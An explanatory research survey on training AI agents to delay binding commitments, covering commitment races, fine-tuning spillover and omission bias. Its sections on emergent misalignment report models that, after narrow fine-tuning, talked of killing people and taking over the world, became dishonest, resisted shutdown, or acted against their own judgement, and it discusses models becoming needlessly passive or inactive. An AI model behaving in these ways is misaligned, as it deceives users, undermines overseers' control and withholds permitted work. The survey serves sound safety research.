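# How training AI agents against early commitments could make them passive, exploitable or less reliable promise-keepers

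## Commitment restraint and its possible side effects

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf by doing things like sending messages, buying things and negotiating with people or other agents. Some researchers worry that advanced agents will bind themselves to demands or threats before they understand the situation or each other. They would like such agents to have *commitment restraint*, the disposition to postpone binding strategic commitments until after adequate deliberation. *Restraint training* would try to produce this disposition, most likely through fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Fine-tuning can also cause *spillover*, or changes in behavior outside the situations that the training was meant to affect. For example, a model that learns to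 postpone binding commitments might also learn to dither, to give in, or to take its own promises lightly.

### Binding commitments and the race to make them

In game theory, an actor makes a commitment by binding itself to a course of action so that backing out becomes impossible or carries a penalty. This definition, given in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, is stricter than the everyday sense of resolving to do something. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft commitment devices, which attach a penalty to backing out, from hard ones, which remove the option altogether, like a general burning the army's boats. Some devices need only one party while others need everyone's consent, and a commitment can be unconditional or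 depend on what others do.

Having fewer options can be an advantage because other people respond to the options you have. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) uses this as the model for a wider danger. In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before the others do, so all of them may bind themselves too early and to incompatible demands, like two drivers who both throw out their steering wheels.

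Anthony DiGiovanni wrote the 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic cooperation failures between powerful AIs. The agenda describes a version of the game of chicken with AIs instead of drivers. Two AIs contest a resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. Neither AI can verify the other's demand until some time after it is locked in, so both may lock in 60% before finding out what the other has done. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

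A made-up example shows how careful agents could still end up there. Suppose that two AIs split a resource evenly, 50 each, if both wait. If only one locks in 60, the other sees this and takes the remaining 40 rather than fight. If both lock in, they fight and get nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the other AI locks in unseen. Locking in is then worth 60(1 − *p*) on average, and waiting is worth 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*. Locking in is better when *p* is below one in five, so an AI that trusts its counterpart to wait has a reason to lock in. In the symmetric equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its odds, each AI locks in a fifth of the time. They fight in one encounter out of 25, and each expects 48 instead of the 50 it would get if both always waited. A more destructive fight would lower the one-in-five threshold, but not to zero.

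The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that an escape clause is enough to fix this. With such a clause, each AI would demand 60% unless it found that the other had committed to an incompatible demand. A counterpart that knows about the clause can exploit it by demanding a lot, which gives each AI a reason to remove it.

### The case for deliberating first, and its limits

Kokotajlo argues for patience because the parties as a group do better if they learn more about the world and each other before committing, even though each does better individually by committing while it still knows little. The earliest commitments are therefore likely to be bad ones. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair split, while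 the other uses a rival formula, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each treats the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to all-out war even though both had modified themselves only for self-protection. Kokotajlo held this view tentatively and was not certain that the problem is a big one.

Humans have already built such devices. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was designed to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership could no longer order one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites it as a case where the feature that made the threat credible also left little chance to call it off. Software can bind itself to a commitment more easily. An AI might rewrite its own code, or hand a task to a subagent whose fixed instructions anyone can audit.

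The Center's more specific concern is that hasty, crude commitments could rule out *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. For instance, two rivals might agree that if talks fail, they will honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. An agent that had already bound itself to fight the real war could not accept that offer.

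The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that agents face little time pressure, because an agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and it can delay reading for as long as it likes. It can also choose penalties that grow with the size of the clash, so that two AIs that each claim 51% of a pie end up with 47% each and avoid catastrophe. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent may do well to add an exception for counterparts that locked in an ultimatum without knowing that the exception existed, and once agents add it, blind early ultimatums become advantageous again. Even under the original argument, agents think carefully before they bind themselves, so it weakens the case for hurrying to train restraint more than the case for restraint itself.

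A more serious objection is that waiting can mean missing good agreements. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes deals that are possible only while neither side knows the outcome, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. In its main example, two great powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If both value resources logarithmically, that gamble is worth the same to each of them as a guaranteed 100 units. An early agreement to share would give each side 5,000, but the deal is no longer available once one side has pulled ahead. An agent that always waits for more information would miss it, which is why "adequate" matters in the definition of commitment restraint. The aim is to deliberate enough and then, sometimes, to commit.

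### What a training example might look like

Suppose an agent is negotiating for a town over water from a shared reservoir. The neighbouring town's agent proposes fixing the shares immediately at 55 to 45, with each side handing its pumps to a controller that nobody can reprogram for ten years. The offer lapses in an hour. The trainers want the first agent to decline to install the controller for now, ask about drought forecasts that neither side has seen, make a counter-offer that it can still withdraw, and say when it expects to be ready to decide.

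A training set would also need cases in which the model could make the tempting commitment itself. For example, it could announce that it has irrevocably instructed its successor never to accept less than 60%, and the desired response would be not to issue that ultimatum. The trainers would collect many examples of both kinds and adjust the model's parameters to make the desired responses more likely.

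Each desired response has several properties at once, and the examples don't indicate which one the trainers cared about. The model that keeps talking about the reservoir avoids a lock-in, but it also delays a decision and declines to make a promise. The model that drops its ultimatum avoids a lock-in too, but it also becomes easier to pressure. The mix of examples could also matter. A set made up mostly of abandoned ultimatums might teach the model to give in, while a set made up mostly of rejected lock-in offers might teach it to refuse.

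### Four acts that are easy to confuse

The training aims to discourage early commitments, in which an agent removes or heavily penalises its own later options before it has deliberated enough, so that others will take those limits into account.

**Making a decision** is much broader than making a commitment. An agent decides whenever it picks a search term, a supplier or a meeting time, and most of these choices are easy to reverse and affect nobody's strategy. Some researchers nevertheless call such decisions commitments. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, use "premature commitment" for an agent that settles early on one reading of a question and so misses useful revisions, although no counterpart is involved and no option disappears. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports that agents in simulated markets had a severe bias toward the first proposal to arrive, which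 gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A little more patience would plainly help these agents, but their problem is a failure to compare offers, not a race to commit first.

Refusing a demand leaves the refuser's options open. An agent can turn down 40% today and accept it tomorrow if it learns something new. A refusal becomes a binding commitment only if the agent also makes it irrevocable, as Kokotajlo's two AIs did. This matters for restraint because an agent that has given up making ultimatums still needs to be able to refuse those made by others.

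**Giving an ordinary promise** is the hardest behavior to separate from a strategic lock-in. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with promises, offers and pledges that an agent makes to its user, such as saying it will do something later. Breaking a promise carries a penalty, so a promise can meet the broad definition of a commitment given above. Promises and lock-ins differ mostly in purpose. A promise gives the other person something to rely on, often at that person's request, whereas a strategic lock-in narrows what the other party can profitably do. In the terms of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the dangerous commitments are mostly unilateral, unconditional and hard, while everyday promises are mostly soft. Trainers will have to decide how to classify the cases in between.

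Whether a language model distinguishes between these acts has to be tested. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) recommends testing related traits, such as "nice", "cooperative" and "high-integrity", by giving the model dilemmas in which they call for different actions and seeing which traits vary together. It also raises the opposite worry, that the effects of fine-tuning on easily staged situations may not carry over to strange future ones. Restraint training could fail in both ways, changing how a model books flights but not how it behaves in a real commitment race.

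### Four candidate spillovers

Three of the possible side effects result from these confusions. If the model treats every decision as a lock-in, the result is *passivity*. If it treats firm refusal as a lock-in, the result is *exploitability*, because a counterpart can extract more from the agent by tailoring its strategy to it. If it treats promises as lock-ins, the result is *weakened promise-keeping*, because it may avoid making promises or come to regard those it has made as open to revision.

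A *changed self-conception* would arise differently, because language models enact a character, or persona, whose traits shape their answers across many subjects. Thousands of examples of holding back could shift that whole character. People take this possibility seriously because of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data leads to broadly harmful behaviour. The hypothetical cases below compare each spillover with the behaviour the trainers would want.

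| Spillover | Situation | Wanted behaviour | Spillover behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passivity | A user asks for the cheapest refundable flight before fares rise at midnight | The agent books it | The agent asks for more time to weigh the options, and the fare expires |
| Exploitability | A supplier raises its price by 20% and calls this final | The agent refuses and makes a counter-offer, without vowing never to pay more | The agent avoids a flat refusal and accepts most of the increase |
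| Weakened promise-keeping | The agent has promised a colleague some data by Thursday, and a more valuable task arrives on Wednesday | The agent sends the data on time | The agent treats the promise as provisional and reopens the question |
| Changed self-conception | A user asks, in an unrelated conversation, whether the model will stand by its refusal to help with fraud | The model says that it will, and does | The model describes itself as something that never settles anything, and wavers |

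Some of this behaviour could predate restraint training. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a study that trained small language models to negotiate, the untrained model often treated reaching an agreement "as valuable in itself" and conceded too readily when the other side resisted. When scheduling meetings, it frequently accepted the proposed slot without comparing it against better ones. A restrained model that concedes too much may have done so before restraint training, so showing spillover requires comparing it with the same model before that training.

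### The Center's warning and the missing experiment

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which itself wants to prevent bad lock-ins, warns in its agenda that interventions of this kind could have "large and negative off-target effects", such as excessively delaying commitments that would support safe Pareto improvements. Delay could do real harm because one mechanism for achieving these improvements, the surrogate goal (a substitute target that an agent adopts to draw threats away from what it really values), arguably works only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment.

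Partly for this reason, the Center looks for narrow capability failures rather than broad patterns of bargaining behaviour. A model fails in this sense if it misjudges whether a proposal is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) after reading the definition, or if it makes a high-stakes decision without investigating such mechanisms when it had good reason to and enough time and tools. Correcting these failures requires much less change to a model's character than teaching it to be slow to commit. The Center's follow-up guide, DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), is also about evaluating models. The warning is a judgement about what could go wrong and is not yet based on any measurement.

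Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model in commitment restraint and then measures any of the four spillovers. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) comes closest, as it gives agents a different bargaining disposition and checks for side effects in other situations. For now, the evidence on restraint has to come from related kinds of training and from the behaviour of models that were never trained in restraint.

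## How narrow training changes behaviour it never mentioned

In fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability to the desired response in each training example. The trainers compute a *loss*, a number that is high when that probability is low, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The loss measures performance only on the training examples, so two versions of a model can reach the same loss on a thousand negotiations and still behave differently when a user wants a flight booked. The version that training produces depends on the starting model and on which parameter changes lower the loss most easily.

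### Four traits that fit the same examples

The trainers want the agent to drop its ultimatum about never accepting less than 60% because an agent that postpones strategic binding would do so. But an agent that avoids decisions would also drop it, because issuing the ultimatum would settle something. So would an agent that avoids obligations, because the ultimatum limits what it can do later, or one that avoids confrontation, because the ultimatum is a threat. More examples of dropped ultimatums would not help distinguish these four traits.

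The traits lead to different behaviour in other situations. Suppose a supplier offers fair terms, the agent has checked them, and waiting would gain nothing. The agent the trainers want signs the contract. An agent that avoids decisions stalls, and one that avoids obligations looks for a way to buy without a contract. An agent that avoids confrontation also signs, and its trait shows only when the supplier overcharges and somebody has to complain.

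*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Later training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. The traits a model picks up therefore depend on what sort of character would give the trained response to that prompt, because training makes the Assistant more like that character in other respects too.

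### A Bayesian example

An idealised learner that follows Bayes' rule shows how much the choice of examples matters. Suppose it considers only two traits, a narrow one (postpone strategic binding) and a broad one (avoid decisions). Before training, it assigns the broad trait twice the probability of the narrow one, perhaps because its pre-training text has more hesitant people than careful strategists. The odds of narrow to broad are 1 to 2. Each example multiplies these odds by the probability of the desired response under the narrow trait divided by its probability under the broad trait.

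If both traits predict an abandoned ultimatum with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 2 even after a thousand such examples.

Training can also include contrast cases, which resemble the target situation but call for the opposite response, such as signing the supplier's contract. Signing has probability 0.9 under the narrow trait and 0.3 under the broad trait, so each case triples the odds in favour of the narrow trait. Ten cases multiply those odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, bringing them to about 29,500 to 1.

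Real contrast cases would probably do less than this calculation suggests. It assumes that the ten cases are independent, but ten near-copies of the same contract carry little more information than one, and one case only moves the odds to 3 to 2. It also leaves out the other rival traits. An agent that avoids confrontation signs a fair contract as readily as the intended agent does, so these ten cases do nothing to rule it out. Finally, a real model does not compute odds. The starting odds stand in for how easily training can reach each trait from the model's initial parameters, which nobody seems to have measured for restraint.

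### The insecure-code experiment

In the best-known case of spillover, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including talk of killing people and taking over the world. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. The team called the result *emergent misalignment*. Experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict it.

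The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that a misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions the original team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions the team had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with broader tests and found the effect again. It was strongest for deception, where the misalignment rate rose by 23 percentage points.

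One variation on the experiment supports the idea that training examples work as evidence about a character. If the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code is a sign of following instructions when the user asked for it, but a sign of malice when the user didn't.

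Training on code is only one of several ways to produce emergent misalignment. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues produced it in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* by training models to stop refusing requests in a single domain, such as cybersecurity.

### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. They first showed that the effect extends beyond code. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, but the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when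 a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

To see what had changed, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*. At each layer, a language model represents every fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. These numbers mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding up a few directions, called features or latents, from a very large dictionary. Because only a few directions are active at once, many match something a person can recognise, like sarcasm.

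The team trained its autoencoder on a middle layer of GPT-4o, using pre-training text, which produced 2.1 million features. They compared the model's activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and chose 1,000 features by how much their activity had risen. A feature can become more active without affecting the model's behaviour, so they tested each one by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the feature to the model's activations as it writes. Ten features had strong effects. Adding one of them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

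The strongest feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Several of the other features relate to sarcasm. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison. They suggest that GPT-4o had already learned such characters from its pre-training text. In their explanation, making one of these characters more active lowers the loss by raising the probability of the wrong answers in the training set, and the character's other habits come with it.

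Their experiments with reinforcement learning support this explanation. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for wrong answers, so it had no malicious text to copy. It still became broadly misaligned, which suggests that the model already had the trait before this training.

Misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers in the training data were bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% were bad, though behavioural tests still detected no misalignment. A model trained for restraint could also pass a behavioural test after relevant internal features had begun to change.

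### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and stay the same everywhere else. It compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the model becomes misaligned more broadly. The general solution reached a lower loss and held up better when perturbed. It also affected the model's predictions more on text like its pre-training data.

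Even a slightly lower loss matters because it means the training data is predicted with higher probability. In the Bayesian example, both traits predicted the abandoned ultimatums with probability 0.9. If the broad trait predicted them with probability 0.95 instead, each ultimatum would shift the odds a little towards the broad trait. After about 200 ultimatums, these shifts would cancel the effect of the ten contrast cases.

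Soligo and colleagues got a model to learn the narrow solution by adding a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions *P* and *Q* over possible responses *r*, it is

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*r*) × log₂( *P*(*r*) / *Q*(*r*) )

where the sum runs over all the responses. Suppose that a model used to book a requested flight straight away 90% of the time and ask for more time in the other 10%, and that after restraint training it does each half the time. With the new behaviour as *P* and the old as *Q*, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. If the training had left its booking behaviour alone, the divergence would be zero.

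A penalty of this type usually enters the training like this:

total loss = loss on the training examples + *λ* × average *D*(new model ‖ original model) on other prompts

The number *λ* sets the weight of the penalty for changing other behaviour. When *λ* is large enough, the general solution no longer has the lowest total loss, because it is penalised for changing other answers.

The hard part of applying this to commitment restraint would be choosing the "other prompts". If the trainers used only trivia and coding questions, the model could learn to hesitate over booking flights without being penalised. If they used prompts too similar to real commitment races, the penalty would counteract the restraint they wanted.

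### Data that looks harmless

Restraint examples contain nothing malicious, so experiments with harmless data are more relevant than those with insecure code. In later work on *weird generalization*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names. The model began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century and stated that the United States had 38 states. This fits the persona account, since the people who used those names mostly lived at that time.

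Anders Woodruff found that fine-tuning models to profess unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, was also enough to cause emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) later used the same dataset to study how the spread of misalignment depends on the format of the training data.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for more cases like these and found thousands, which suggests that they are not rare flukes. The team chose eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed, and looked for ordinary-looking datasets of about 150 examples that would make a model show one of them in a way that was hard to predict from the data. The search produced 6,575 datasets, although they vary in how natural and how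 surprising they are. One consists of everyday questions and answers that have nothing to do with distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The search used a single small model, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models the team tried.

Ye and colleagues also asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick the side effect of each from the list of eight. In 63% of cases, the researchers picked a behaviour that the dataset did produce. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets produce several of the behaviours. A leading language model scored 86%, though partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was a side effect of most of the datasets.

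Ye and colleagues searched for harmless datasets with bizarre side effects, so their results don't show that a typical harmless dataset has one. Many of the effects they found are also modest, and some disappear when they repeat the training. But side effects also occur in ordinary development. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a business-skills dataset it had used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. Business skills are closer to commitment restraint than insecure code or bird names are.

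### Rival explanations

The persona account is popular but not settled. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play distinct characters. They had four families of models answer a 30-item questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different characters, and repeated each question ten times. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings, 0 or 5, in 73% of its answers, up from 19% before. When models answered the same question again in the same role, their consistency was 75% lower on average than before the training, by the paper's measure. The models did about as well as before on a standard knowledge test, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain these changes.

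Costa and Vicente's control group is more relevant to restraint training. Models they fine-tuned on secure code lost 60% of their consistency, and GPT-4o's share of extreme answers rose to 48%. Much of the instability therefore came from fine-tuning itself. If a restraint-trained model wavers between answers, the cause might be this general effect rather than a learned reluctance to commit, so researchers need to compare it with a model that had the same amount of training on something unrelated.

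Li and colleagues reject the persona account and argue that harmful behaviour spreads most to prompts that the model represents similarly to the training prompts. They used the original model's activations, from before any harmful training, to measure each test prompt's distance from the average training prompt. The nearer a test prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such pattern on average. Li and colleagues argue that distance should have mattered as little in the fine-tuned models if fine-tuning had given them a generally evil character.

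They also found that putting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on average. They disputed Soligo and colleagues' finding that different harmful datasets push models in the same internal direction. The directions were similar among datasets written as advice or chat, but differed from those of datasets written as code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from about 4% to 15%.

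These results count against the idea that narrow training changes a model's whole character in the same way every time. They are less of a problem for the evidence from Wang and colleagues, who changed the models' behaviour by intervening directly on particular features. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that different datasets activate different mixtures of features, and that the insecure-code model differed from the others. Fine-tuning may strengthen a character that shows most on prompts similar to the training data.

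The two accounts lead to different expectations about restraint. If the effect weakens with distance from the training tasks, a model trained to hold back in high-stakes negotiations should become more hesitant when haggling or scheduling than when writing poems or fixing code. If the model's whole character shifts, the hesitation could appear wherever such a character would hesitate.

### How reliably the effect appears

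Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three other models became misaligned in only one run.

In the same experiments, misalignment tended to appear late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two affected models, had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its misalignment appeared. On average across the runs that became misaligned, stopping just before misalignment appeared would have kept 93% of what the model learned about the task.

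Other 2026 results suggest that early stopping has a drawback, because it limits the spread of a trait mainly by limiting how much of the trait the model learns. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five smaller models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one subject and measured the same behaviour in others. They plotted the rate of bad answers in the training subject against the rate elsewhere, using a probit scale, which stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. For each pair of subjects, the points for all the models fell close to a single line. Training for longer or shorter mostly moved a model along that line, so a model trained for less time gave fewer bad answers elsewhere mainly because it had learned to give fewer in the training subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What Shapes Emergent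 Misalignment?* None of the learning schedules they tried reached an equally low loss with much better behaviour elsewhere.

The two sets of results may be partly compatible. On an invented line of this kind, with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −1.5, a model that misbehaves 16% of the time in the training subject would misbehave 1% of the time elsewhere. At 50% in the training subject, the rate elsewhere would be 7%, and at 84% it would be 24%. A test with a few hundred answers could easily miss the 1% rate, which would make the spread seem to begin later than it did.

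Early stopping would probably help less with restraint than with insecure code, because the trained behaviour and its possible side effect are more alike. Schreiber and Goldstein tested a fairly close pair by training models on bad medical advice and checking them for general untruthfulness. Stopping early avoided the untruthfulness in 67% of cases, and the two behaviours were harder to separate than in the insecure code case. Postponing a lock-in and postponing a decision are even more alike. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, spread almost one for one. A model that flattered users on legal questions did so about as often on financial ones. Unsafe advice usually spread less, so some traits evidently spread more easily than others.

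Surface features of the data, such as answer length, can also distort results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately fine-tuned a model on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to reverse the effects of the bad advice and protect the model against more of it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the protection disappeared once the team matched their lengths. Length could also distort the results of training for restraint, because a response that asks questions and makes a counter-offer is usually longer than one that accepts a deal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the spread as still contested. It pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and checks separately for lost ability, which can look like misalignment.

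### From harmful data to restraint data

Restraint training is unlikely to produce a model that talks about killing people. Training on secure code or correct advice did not, and an agent that declines a ten-year lock-in is much more like those controls than like an assistant that hides security holes. But restraint training could still have broad effects, because in these experiments a few thousand examples on one subject, and sometimes a few hundred, changed how a model behaved on subjects the examples never mentioned. The experiment with bird names shows that the examples needn't be harmful.

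The experiments are much less useful for predicting which trait would spread. Most characters who would write insecure code are unpleasant, but those who might drop an ultimatum are more varied, and include a patient diplomat, a timid employee and somebody who has never kept a promise. Wang and colleagues found a toxic persona by comparing models before and after training. The same method could be used to look for a timid persona, but only once a model has been trained for restraint.

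The wording of the examples probably matters, as it did when users asked for the insecure code. An agent that says "I want to see the drought forecast first, and I'll give you an answer by Friday" sounds like the diplomat. One that says "I'd rather not commit to anything right now" could be any of the three. It seems sensible for trainers to choose the first kind of response. But machine learning researchers did badly at guessing side effects from the data, so trainers shouldn't expect to learn which trait they have taught by reading their own examples.

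## Indecision and excessive waiting

*Passivity* means waiting when acting now would be worth more, judged by what the agent knew at the time. If the town's agent asks for the drought forecast before handing over its pumps, and the forecast is due before the offer lapses, waiting is sensible rather than passive. Judging by the outcome instead would fault a patient agent that lost a good offer through bad luck and excuse a passive one that avoided a bad deal it had no reason to suspect.

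### When waiting pays

Suppose a deal is worth +100 with probability 0.8 and −100 with probability 0.2, and that waiting reveals which. Signing now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 on average. An agent that waits signs only if the deal turns out to be good, so it never takes the loss, but the offer may be gone by then. If the offer survives with probability *q*, waiting is worth 80*q* on average, which is better than signing now only when *q* exceeds 75%. If the offer has a 10% chance of lapsing each day, waiting is better when the answer takes two days (81% survival) but not when it takes three (73%).

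Suppose an agent earns 60 by signing an offer at once, while waiting earns 80 if the offer survives and nothing if it doesn't. Waiting then earns less on average whenever the chance of survival is below 75%. If half the offers survive with probability 95% and the other half with probability 30%, an agent that always waits averages 76 on the durable offers and 24 on the fleeting ones. Its overall average is 50, which is worse than the 60 it would get by signing everything at once. An agent that checks how likely each offer is to last, and waits only for the durable ones, averages 68.

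The 75% threshold depends on the details of the deal:

| Version of the deal | Signing now | Waiting, if the offer is sure to survive | Survival chance above which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| A bad deal costs 300 instead of 100 | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| Waiting brings an answer that is right only 90% of the time | 60 | 70 | 86% |
| The agent can cancel a bad deal for a fee of 10 | 78 | 80 | 97.5% |
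| Waiting reveals nothing | 60 | 60 | Waiting never pays |

Commitment restraint applies only to binding moves. When an agent can cancel for a small fee, it gains almost nothing by waiting. A passive agent misses this and hesitates as much over booking a refundable flight as over signing a ten-year contract.

A patient agent should also be able to say how the answer it is waiting for could change its decision. But Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Says Block, Still Acts* that a model can judge that an action should be blocked and still prefer to take it, so a test of restraint has to look at what the agent does as well as what it says.

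### Omission bias

*Omission bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Counting how often a model recommends inaction can't measure this bias, because inaction is sometimes right. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) instead ask about each dilemma twice, reversing what happens if nobody intervenes.

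In one of their dilemmas, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to put it down humanely. In the action frame, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the omission frame, the friend is about to do it anyway, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Consistent answers in favor of putting the deer down would be yes in the action frame and no in the omission frame, and consistent answers against it would be the reverse. A model that answers no both times leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die in the other, so its answers can't come from a view about whether the deer should be put down.

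The benchmark therefore reports three rates, which add up to 100%. The omission bias rate is the share of dilemmas where the model answers no both times, the action bias rate is the share where it answers yes both times, and the frame-consistent rate is the share where it favours the same outcome both times. A model that answered by flipping a coin would score 25%, 25% and 50%.

Across eight models, the omission bias rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. In each of three model families, the larger model had the lower rate. In the Llama 3.1 family, the rate was 49% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 11% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had the highest action bias rate, 22.7%, meaning it often favoured stepping in whatever the outcome, so a low omission bias rate does not always indicate steady judgement. Five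 further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had omission bias rates between 6% and 25%.

These rates come from unusually hard cases. Lee and colleagues started with 657 paired dilemmas and had a language model answer each one as five different moral philosophers. They kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least two philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models averaged 30% omission bias on these dilemmas, compared with 17% on a random sample of the full set.

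Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias with different prompts. Asking the models to think step by step before answering lowered the average omission bias rate from 30% to 14%, but raised the action bias rate from 6% to 14%. Omission bias rose to 40% when the models gave a tentative answer, then the best case against it, then a final answer. It rose to 57% when they gave a tentative answer and then imagined the situation with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model in doubt leans towards "no", and that once it has written this down, its later reasoning mostly defends it. If they are right, a restraint example that opens with "I'll hold off for now" and then gives reasons might teach more passivity than one that works through the reasons first, though nobody has tested this.

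The paired-frame test also shows how much passivity can differ from commitment restraint. Suppose the neighbouring town has already arranged for the controller to take over both sets of pumps at midnight unless somebody objects. An agent with commitment restraint would object, while one that merely prefers inaction would do nothing and let the ten-year lock-in go ahead. Restraint training that taught only a preference for inaction would therefore fail to prevent early commitments whenever they happened by default.

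### Saying no and doing nothing

In OMIT, inaction always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model biased towards answering "no" would appear biased towards inaction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested an earlier generation of models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a question says, and instead found that they leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreement or disagreement.

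Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used 1.35 million trials on ten recent models to separate the possible causes of this bias. The trials varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing, which answer came first, and whether the answers were words or neutral labels such as A and B. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias towards "no" of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. The word accounted for 0.70 of this and its position for the other 0.21. Huang found no clear sign that the model preferred to reject the proposals. GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, passed the usual test with reversed questions but had a bias of 0.42 towards an affirmative verdict, whichever label stood for it.

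A rise in the omission bias rate after restraint training could therefore mean just that the model says "no" more often. Some of the questions should be worded so that "yes" means inaction, as in "Will you let your friend go ahead?" Another solution is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. When Huang did this, two classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored.

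### Fine-tuning as a source of the bias
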